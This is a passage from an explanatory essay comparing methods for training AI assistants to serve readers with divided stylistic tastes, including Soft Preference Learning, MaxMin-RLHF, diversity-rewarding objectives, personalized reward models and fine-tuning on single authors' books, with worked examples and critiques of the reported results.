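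For each answer, the second version predicts how many annotators would choose each rating from 1 to 5. It treats the answer as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

The success rates reported earlier for these models, 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of detection. They are about 16 percentage points higher than those of Bradley-Terry models of the same size, but still weak. If a detector's scores for both kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 65% that catches 38% of the divisive pairs will also wrongly flag 20% of the others.

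Even with a perfect detector, the developer would still have to choose a voice. In the earlier example, where each reader gets 10 points of enjoyment from her favourite voice, 1 from the plain voice and none from the others, the lyrical voice has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while the plain voice has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0. The developer will choose the lyrical voice if she goes by the mean, but the plain voice if she subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them specially, and leave training an assistant on distributional rewards to future work. In this population every comparison between two voices is divisive, so removing them all would leave the assistant with the habits it started with.

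The spread also doesn't show which readers disagree. If instead the same fifth of readers got 10 points from all five distinctive voices and everyone else got none, each voice would have the same mean and spread as before. Alternating between the voices would make sense for the original five groups, but here it would give the same fifth of readers 10 points every time and the rest nothing.

### Letting output follow the votes

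Slocum and colleagues change the training objective and leave the reward model alone. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs. It keeps the assistant close to its starting version, and it rewards the assistant for spreading probability over many answers. Standard training gives both jobs the weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the second its own weight, α, so training maximizes

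average score + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Entropy is the average of −log π(y) over the assistant's answers, and is high when the assistant spreads its output widely. Cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y), and is high when the assistant writes answers that its starting version would rarely have given. The best solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(score(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the standard result. A larger α flattens the differences between scores. The table applies the formula to the five-group population, with equal starting odds and β = 0.1.

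| α | Plain voice | Each distinctive voice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | 99.9995% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 86.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 44.4% | 11.1% |

Slocum and colleagues describe the result at α = 1 as proportional representation, but here the plain voice gets 44.4% of the output even though it is nobody's favourite. The method treats this population the same as the earlier one, in which 44% of readers like the plain voice best, because the vote totals are the same.

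A developer may not be able to use α = 1. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct at β = 0.1 with values of α from 0.1 to 1.1. The method worked best somewhere between the standard setting and proportional output, and quality fell at higher values of α. Besides the careless votes mentioned earlier, a probable reason is that a large α weakens the starting version's good tendencies along with its bad ones. If that version was a thousand times as likely to write an ordinary letter to a landlord as a gothic one, the odds shrink to about two to one at α = 1, unless the reward model scores the gothic letter lower.

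People usually get more varied answers by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities of the possible next words, or pieces of words, more equal. One strange word makes the next more likely to be strange, so the text soon breaks down. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the doctor stories described earlier contains "Dr. Amelia felded her sibling's warm hand" and then turns into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning instead makes the probabilities of whole answers more equal, while keeping the better of any two answers more likely.

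To compare the methods, Slocum and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They plotted each of three measures of variety against each of three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine plots. In six, it also beat every alternative method of choosing words that they tried. However, they measured quality with AI models and probability scores, and the requests in the main quality benchmark mostly concerned programming, business and software.

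The doctor stories suggest that the voice may change little. With α at 0.2, the doctors become Alanna and Emma Hughes, and the patients become a mother and a younger sister. But both stories are still as sentimental as the ones about Dr. Amelia, with "golden rays" falling through the hospital window in one and a heart trembling in the other. Two examples prove little, but new names and relatives alone are enough to raise some measures of variety.

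### Serving a random reader

If first choices should count, the developer can draw a reader at random for each answer and write in that reader's favourite voice. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship. In the five-group population, it gives each distinctive voice 20% of the output and the plain voice none. In the earlier population, where 60% of readers prefer lyrical prose and 40% comic prose, it produces the two styles in those proportions. Soft Preference Learning at α = 1 would instead make about 43% of the output lyrical, a third plain and a quarter comic.

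To apply the rule, the developer must know which annotator cast each vote, which ordinary preference data don't show. The developer would also have to train the assistant to write for each group when it receives that group's label, and then draw a label at random for each new request. Drawing a different annotator's preferences at every training step doesn't work, because the rewards average out over thousands of steps and the assistant learns to satisfy the average.

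Serving readers' favourite voices at random ignores how much they like their second choice. If a reader scores her favourite voice 10, the plain voice 1 and the others 0, and gets her favourite one time in five, she averages 2 points per answer, compared with 1 for the plain voice. If the scores are 3, 2 and 0, she averages 0.6, compared with 2 for the plain voice. With n equal groups, the random rule beats the plain voice only if readers enjoy their favourite more than n times as much as the plain voice, with the voices they like least scored as zero. More groups therefore make the rule harder to justify, and also make the plain voice harder to beat in a vote.

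### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, borrow from the theory of collective choice the egalitarian principle of judging an outcome by how well the worst-off group does. They also prove that training on a single reward model inevitably falls short for any group with unusual tastes, and that the shortfall grows as the group's share of the population shrinks.

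The method first sorts annotators into groups. The developer decides how many groups to look for and sets up one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts her choices, then trains each reward model on its own group's votes. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

The algorithm then trains the assistant. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average score for the assistant's current answers and adjusts the assistant to raise that score, subject to the usual KL penalty. When another group's score becomes the lowest, the algorithm tries to raise that one instead.

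If the assistant must use one voice for everyone, this rule picks the plain voice in the five-group population. However much readers love their favourite styles, plain prose gives every group something, while lyrical prose would give four groups nothing. So a rule designed to protect minorities can produce the same compromise style that critics blame on minorities being outvoted.

If the assistant may mix voices, whether the max-min rule makes it write blandly depends on how much more readers enjoy their favorite voice than the plain one. If each of five groups' enjoyment is 10 for its favorite distinctive voice, 1 for the plain voice and 0 for the others, an equal mix of the five distinctive voices gives every group an average of 2, so the rule selects the mix. If the values are 3, 2 and 0, the mix averages 0.6, so the rule selects the plain voice. The rule also keeps the mix balanced, because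 if one voice took over, the other groups would become the worst off and training would shift back toward their voices. When training maximizes average ratings instead, a small advantage can lead the assistant to use one distinctive voice all the time.

Preference comparisons may not show which of these two populations the developer has, because consistent readers vote the same way in both. The comparisons also don't show who is worst off. They determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every score in the lyrical group's reward model would not change the votes it predicts. But it would make lyrical readers look satisfied, so training would neglect them. The developer has to choose a common zero, for example by giving the starting version's answers an average score of 0 in every group.

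The number of groups a developer looks for also matters. Suppose there are five groups of readers but the developer looks for only two, and puts lyrical, comic and gothic readers in one and hard-boiled and confessional readers in the other. If annotators compare every pair of voices equally often, the plain voice has the highest average win rate in both groups, at 80% or more. Both reward models then rank it first, so protecting the worse-off group can only produce plain prose.

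### What the max-min experiments show

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using film reviews. In their data, a simulated 80% majority wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one kind of review could please everyone. It is harder to please everyone with one version of a scene when some readers want it lyrical and others want it hard-boiled.

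A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators by following written descriptions of their preferences. The test used three pairs of groups with different preferences, and in all three pairs the algorithm sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained assistant's answers over the original Tulu model's.

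| Training | Pair 1, group A | Pair 1, group B | Pair 2, group A | Pair 2, group B | Pair 3, group A | Pair 3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten in A for each one in B | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

When group B was a small minority, training on a single reward model made the assistant worse for group B than the original model was. MaxMin-RLHF did 10 to 15 percentage points better for group B, with no visible loss for group A. However, it appears to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, group B gains 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

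Simulated annotators don't always fall into groups so neatly. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 annotators, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical, formal ones. Their sorting method recovered these groups only partly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate reward models for the groups it found still predicted 67.9% of choices correctly, compared with 46.9% for a single pooled model. The pooled model did worse than guessing, so it may have had faults besides mixing tastes. They also didn't train an assistant on these reward models, so their result doesn't show how to divide an assistant's output.

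### Rewarding unusual answers

Another approach rewards good answers that are unlike the assistant's other answers, without trying to find taste groups. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing which pairs of answers the assistant learns from. For each prompt, the assistant writes a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) would normally choose the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest-scoring one. The new method chooses the most unusual of the answers near the top of the score range and rejects the most typical of those near the bottom.

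A threshold, ρ, sets how close to the top or bottom of the range an answer must be, as a percentage of that range. An answer can count as unusual if the assistant was unlikely to write it, if its words are rare in the pool, or if an AI judge rates it as unusual.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked for random characters, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. GPT-4o's 10,000 characters had only about 255 different names and 38 different occupations. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid. After DPO on answers that the model wrote during training, an average of 8.5% of the names, birthplaces and occupations were distinct. With the new method, the average was 54.1%, and an automatic quality score was about the same.

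In the second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, its lists were 74.6% more varied than after DPO and scored 6.4% lower for quality. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists written after DPO contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of the lists. After the new training, the lists contained 58 different words.

The gain was much smaller in actual stories. The researchers gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each. Stories based on lists from the ρ = 30% version contained 15% more distinct words than those based on lists from the DPO version, and their quality score was 2% lower. At ρ = 50%, they contained 30% more distinct words and scored 7% lower. Because the original model wrote every story, the style may have stayed the same even though the material changed.

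The five-group population shows why the threshold matters. The plain voice scores about 1.39 above each distinctive voice. If the pool contains only well-written answers in these six voices, then at ρ = 30% only the plain answers are near the top and all the distinctive ones are near the bottom, so the method would train the assistant away from every reader's favourite. If the pool also contains clumsy answers that score 4 points below the distinctive ones, the range is wider. The distinctive voices then pass the 30% threshold, and the method favours whichever voice is rarest. At ρ = 10% they would fail again. A method for increasing variety can therefore preserve the compromise style if the reward model scores everyone's favourites lower.

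*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs but changes their weights. It measures how much each story differs from others written for the same prompt, and gives good stories more weight in training if they differ more. The stories come from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, according to VentureBeat's *Midjourneys surprise new research on making LLMs write more creatively*. This is an advantage because the assistant can learn from voices it would never have produced itself. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports more varied texts without a significant loss of quality.

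Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a version that samples several answers to a prompt and multiplies each one's quality score by a score for how much it differs from the others. An answer that scores 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for difference earns 0.18, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36. Multiplying the scores keeps nonsense from earning a high reward just for being different, but the assistant can still trade some quality for novelty.

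There is some evidence that people notice the results of training for variety. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught models to mark stretches of text in which they should write more like a base model. Annotators rated the resulting stories as more creative than those of ordinary assistants 70.3% of the time. But a reader can find a story creative without enjoying it, and the overall rate doesn't show whether annotators preferred the same stories.

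### Variety that matches nobody's taste

None of these methods for rewarding unusual answers uses information about what different readers like. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which develops sets of standing instructions for creative writing, defines diversity as the expected difference between two answers drawn independently from the model. An assistant could score well on this measure by writing the same plain scene with different names, dishes and weather.

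It could also add voices that nobody wants. Lanchantin and colleagues aim to make all sufficiently good answers about equally likely. If six voices were good enough, each would get about 17% of the output, regardless of how many people liked it. If the reward model also gave high enough scores to telegram-style restaurant scenes, that voice would get an equal share too.

Stories can vary on the surface and still share a familiar structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' emotional arcs and openings became less varied even in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve diversity. Researchers usually judge such techniques by more superficial measures of vocabulary and meaning. A reward for variety can also only reinforce what a model is able to write, so the method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) adds a step before reinforcement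 learning. It continues the base model's training on a collection of creative writing chosen for its range of styles and narratives.

To test whether the added variety serves readers with different tastes, researchers could show the same readers several answers from each method and ask which they would keep. A useful method would raise the share of readers who found at least one answer they loved. Increasing only the number of different words would not help most readers.

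### When a reader wanted a particular voice

A reader who wanted a lyrical restaurant scene and got a hard-boiled one doesn't benefit when someone else gets the lyrical version. In the five-group population, the random-reader rule gives her one of her least favourite voices in four answers out of five, while the plain voice is never among her least favourites. The table shows the average reader's resulting gain or loss per answer.

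| Rule | Enjoyment of 10, 1 and 0 | Enjoyment of 3, 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice only | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Equal shares for all six voices | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Random reader's favourite | 2.0 | 0.6 |

No rule is best for both populations. Soft Preference Learning always ranks between the best and the worst of the four, so it might suit a developer who doesn't know how strongly readers care.

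The averages matter most to someone who reads many short answers. For a novel, the assistant would have to pick a voice at random once and keep it, or the style would change from chapter to chapter. Every reader would have the same chance of getting a voice they like, but four in five would get a whole book in one they don't enjoy. If readers' enjoyment is 10 for their preferred voice, 1 for the plain voice and 0 for the others, a cautious reader might reasonably accept the plain voice even though its average is lower.

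Randomness is less of a problem when the reader can choose among several results. If the assistant wrote three openings in different distinctive voices, they would include her favourite 60% of the time, and five would always include it. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics. On hard school problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO, while on easier problems DPO did better. A program can quickly reject 127 wrong solutions, but a person has to read each draft before rejecting it. Offering several versions is therefore practical for slogans and opening paragraphs, but much less so for long stories.

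People other than the one who made the request may also read the result. Someone who publishes an AI-written story might be happy with the plain version, while people who read dozens of such stories are tired of it. Varying the voice would help those readers even if the author had no strong preference. But an author who wanted a particular voice would have to keep asking until it came up.

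## Giving different readers different styles

An assistant that knew each reader's favourite voice could write the restaurant scene lyrically for one reader and plainly for another, without combining their tastes or choosing a voice at random. It would have to learn what each reader likes and be able to write that way.

### Inferring taste from a few choices

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train two networks together. An encoder turns several comparisons that a reader has already answered into a list of numbers, z. A reward model uses z to score each answer for that reader, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts these scores into predictions of the reader's choices.

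Training adjusts both networks so that some of a person's choices help predict their other choices. A penalty keeps z close to a standard value unless the choices justify moving it. The developer only needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, and doesn't have to sort people into groups or know anything about their background.

The users in the tests were simulated. Two of them ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two. Others chose between answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each of these users always chose the answer that scored higher on one quality. The table shows how often three kinds of reward model predicted a user's choice.

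| Simulated users | One score per answer | A range of scores per answer | Scores that depend on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, disputed pets | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two users, two qualities (GPT-2) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Two users, two qualities (Llama 2 7B) | 47% | 50% | 76% |
| Four users, four qualities (GPT-2) | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of personalization, because Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all the users agreed. When two users always disagree, any single score is right for only one of them, so an ordinary model can't exceed about 50% accuracy. The personalized model was still wrong about a quarter of the time, even though each user followed one rule without exception.

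The procedure needed little data from each user. The researchers compare it to a survey in which a new user answers two to eight questions from a fixed list. When they reversed a quarter of the users' answers, the personalized model still beat the ordinary one. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information and the two models did equally well.

In the population of five equal taste groups, an assistant could identify a reader's group with a few questions. It could show her the plain scene beside the lyrical one, then beside the comic one and so on, stopping when she preferred the distinctive version. If she answers consistently, this takes 2.8 questions on average and at most four. Less consistent readers need more. For example, if there are two equally common groups and a reader picks her own group's voice 70% of the time, the assistant can identify her group with 70% accuracy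 from one answer, 84% from five and 90% from nine.

The more a reader likes the plain voice, her second choice, the surer the assistant should be of her favourite before it writes in that voice instead. With the earlier values of 10 for her favourite voice, 1 for the plain voice and 0 for the others, it should write in the voice it guesses she likes best if that guess is more than 10% likely to be right. If the values are 3, 2 and 0, the threshold rises to 67%.

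Comparisons don't reveal these values or the scale of each reader's scores. To train one assistant on many readers' scores, Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the reader prefers that answer to others. This probability lies between 0 and 1 for every reader. Like a Borda count, this method ignores how much the reader cares. In their language tests, they trained only a reward model, so the results don't show whether an assistant's prose would change.

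The method can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that z sometimes stops carrying information about the reader, so the system scores answers the same way for everyone even after collecting each reader's preferences. When they trained the system on UltraFeedback users with two or four kinds of preference, all the users ended up in a single cluster. Kim and Kim suggest that the reward model can predict enough choices from the answers alone, so it learns to ignore z.

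As a remedy, Kim and Kim invent an opposite for each reader, someone who would have made the reverse choice in every pair. In a run that worked, reversing the choices roughly flipped the sign of z's central value, while in a run that failed it changed nothing. Kim and Kim add a training term that encourages the flip, and report fewer failures and better predictions. Developers could use the same reversal to check any personalized assistant, since one that writes the same prose from someone's answers and from their exact opposites isn't using those answers.

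### Learning from a reader's own writing

In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) have a language model describe the user's taste in words. Their method, PROSE, starts with something the user has written, such as an email. The model writes its own version for the same task, compares it with the user's and drafts a description of her preferences. It then writes another version based on the description, compares again and revises the description. It repeats this until the description stops changing, the two texts match or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

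Next, the model splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and rates how well the user's earlier samples support each part, from −2 to 2. It drops the parts with low average ratings, which may describe only one email. For each new task, it looks up at most three relevant samples and the preferences it inferred from them. This method requires no retraining, and the user can read and correct the description.

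PROSE did 33% better on emails and summaries than CIPHER, an earlier method that learns from users' edits. A simpler method puts the user's samples straight into the prompt, and adding PROSE's description to those samples improved the results by at most 9%. GPT-4o played the users, following lists of preferences that the researchers had written, so the test covered only preferences that can be put into words.

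Readers' actual tastes may be harder to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including fiction, journalism and mathematics. They compared models that could use only written criteria and simple programs with models trained directly on the texts and judgments. In journalism and law, the criteria and programs captured at least 85% of the preference that the directly trained models could predict. In a group of fields that included creative writing, they captured 61% to 85%. Models that put more emphasis on written criteria lost more of the preferences that the criteria didn't cover.

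A description such as "likes vivid but restrained prose" may therefore omit part of what a reader responds to. Her choices between actual scenes could capture more of it, though she couldn't read or correct the resulting list of numbers.

Writing samples are also limited because people don't always write in the style they like to read. Someone who sends terse emails may love lyrical fiction. Corrections to an assistant's drafts are doubtful evidence too. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that the draft influences what the user writes. For example, a reader who tidies up a bland restaurant scene may leave most of it bland.

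### Asking for a style

Readers can also state their taste directly, by writing instructions or choosing a preset personality. ChatGPT's former Nerdy personality changed the vocabulary of answers even for people who had not chosen it. A developer who trains one model for several taste groups would therefore have to check whether the style meant for one group is showing up in another's answers.

An assistant can change its vocabulary without changing the rest of its style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but are poor at changing its underlying reasoning. It recommends prompts for immediate needs and further training for lasting preferences. OLMo wrote uniform story endings even when instructed to match each story's voice, which supports the paper's doubts about prompts.

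*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports a more demanding test of instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes received the same prompts.

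Pangram's detector still identified 97% of the models' passages as AI writing. In one of them, Gemini imitates Junot Díaz's story of a man whose fiancée discovers his affairs. It copies the Spanish words and addresses the narrator as "you", as Díaz does, but it also describes guilt as "a suffocating blanket of remorse". One expert reader objected that the imitation explains everything, whereas Díaz lets readers draw their own conclusions. The instructions had changed surface features of the writing but not the house style. These models are old, and newer ones may follow such prompts better.

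### Models trained on one author's books

In the same study, the researchers then trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the work of a different living author. They bought each author's books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt, and the copy learned to turn the description back into the author's words. The researchers kept the test passages out of the training data.

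The judges were 28 of the creative-writing graduates and students, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. They saw an AI passage and a human imitation without knowing which was which. Some chose the one they thought was better written, and others chose the one they thought was closer to an original passage by the author. The table shows how often they picked the AI passage. The figures for prompting are averages across the three models.

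| Judges | AI writer | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
| Experts | Trained on the author | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| General readers | Trained on the author | 80% | 70% |

The published odds ratios make these differences look larger than they are. For the experts' judgments of style, the paper reports a ratio of 8.16 in favour of the trained models. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. In a choice between two passages, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the actual odds. The experts chose the trained models about three times out of four, whereas odds of 8.16 would mean about eight times out of nine.

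The human writers were also imitating someone else, so beating them doesn't show that a model is as good as Díaz. The trained models were trained on an author's complete works, while the writers' prompts contained 20 excerpts. The researchers had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrases in the trained models' passages before anyone judged them.

Success varied widely between authors. Readers judged the AI passage closer to the original in 98% of comparisons for Roxane Gay and 97% for Margaret Atwood, but in 51% for Annie Ernaux and 18% for Tony Tulathimutte, the only one of the 30 authors below half. Readers preferred the AI passage for writing quality in 49% of comparisons for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee, the lowest rate, and in 92% for Cheryl Strayed, the highest.

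These rates reflect single passages more than authors, because each trained model supplied only one passage, which readers compared with three human imitations. One unlucky passage could therefore explain Tulathimutte's result. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgments behind each rate. Tulathimutte has published only two books, but the amount of training text made no clear difference across all the authors.

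Readers did not always prefer the more faithful imitation. They judged the Ishiguro passage closer to his style 94% of the time, but slightly preferred the writing in the human imitations.

### Beyond a model's ability, or suppressed

GPT-4o had already been trained as an assistant before this training began. One to three passes over an author's books gave it a voice that experts usually found more faithful than a trained writer's imitation. Pangram's detection rate fell from 97% to 3%. The trained version of the Díaz passage includes the line "Let's be honest: You were sloppy", which is unlike ChatGPT's usual style. Such a model can therefore write in a distinctive voice, at least for a few hundred words and when given the events to describe.

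It is less clear whether default training had suppressed these voices or GPT-4o learned them from the books. More training text did not help, which slightly favours suppression, because it should have helped if the model were learning each voice from nothing. But even the smallest training set contained 0.89 million tokens, which is plenty to learn from.

A better test would give a base model and its assistant version the same 20 excerpts, without further training. If the base model produced a good Díaz passage and the assistant did not, the assistant's training would have suppressed the ability. That result would still not show that divided tastes were the cause, because narrow SFT examples, AI judges or a taste shared by all annotators could have the same effect. Training on one author's books could undo that effect whatever its cause.

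General readers chose the trained models' passages as better written 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the prompted models' passages. This weakens the explanation that general readers like the house style best, because if they did, the models should have lost votes by moving away from it. The comparison is indirect, because the authors and AI models differed between the two conditions and nobody judged a prompted passage against a trained one.

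The general readers also disagreed about individual passages. Their agreement on the quality of the trained models' writing (κ) was only 0.12, compared with 0.67 for the experts. Without repeat judgments, it is impossible to tell how much of that disagreement came from differences in taste.

### Choosing whose taste counts

A developer who wants only one style can still choose whose judgments shape it. In Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the judges are professional writers. —
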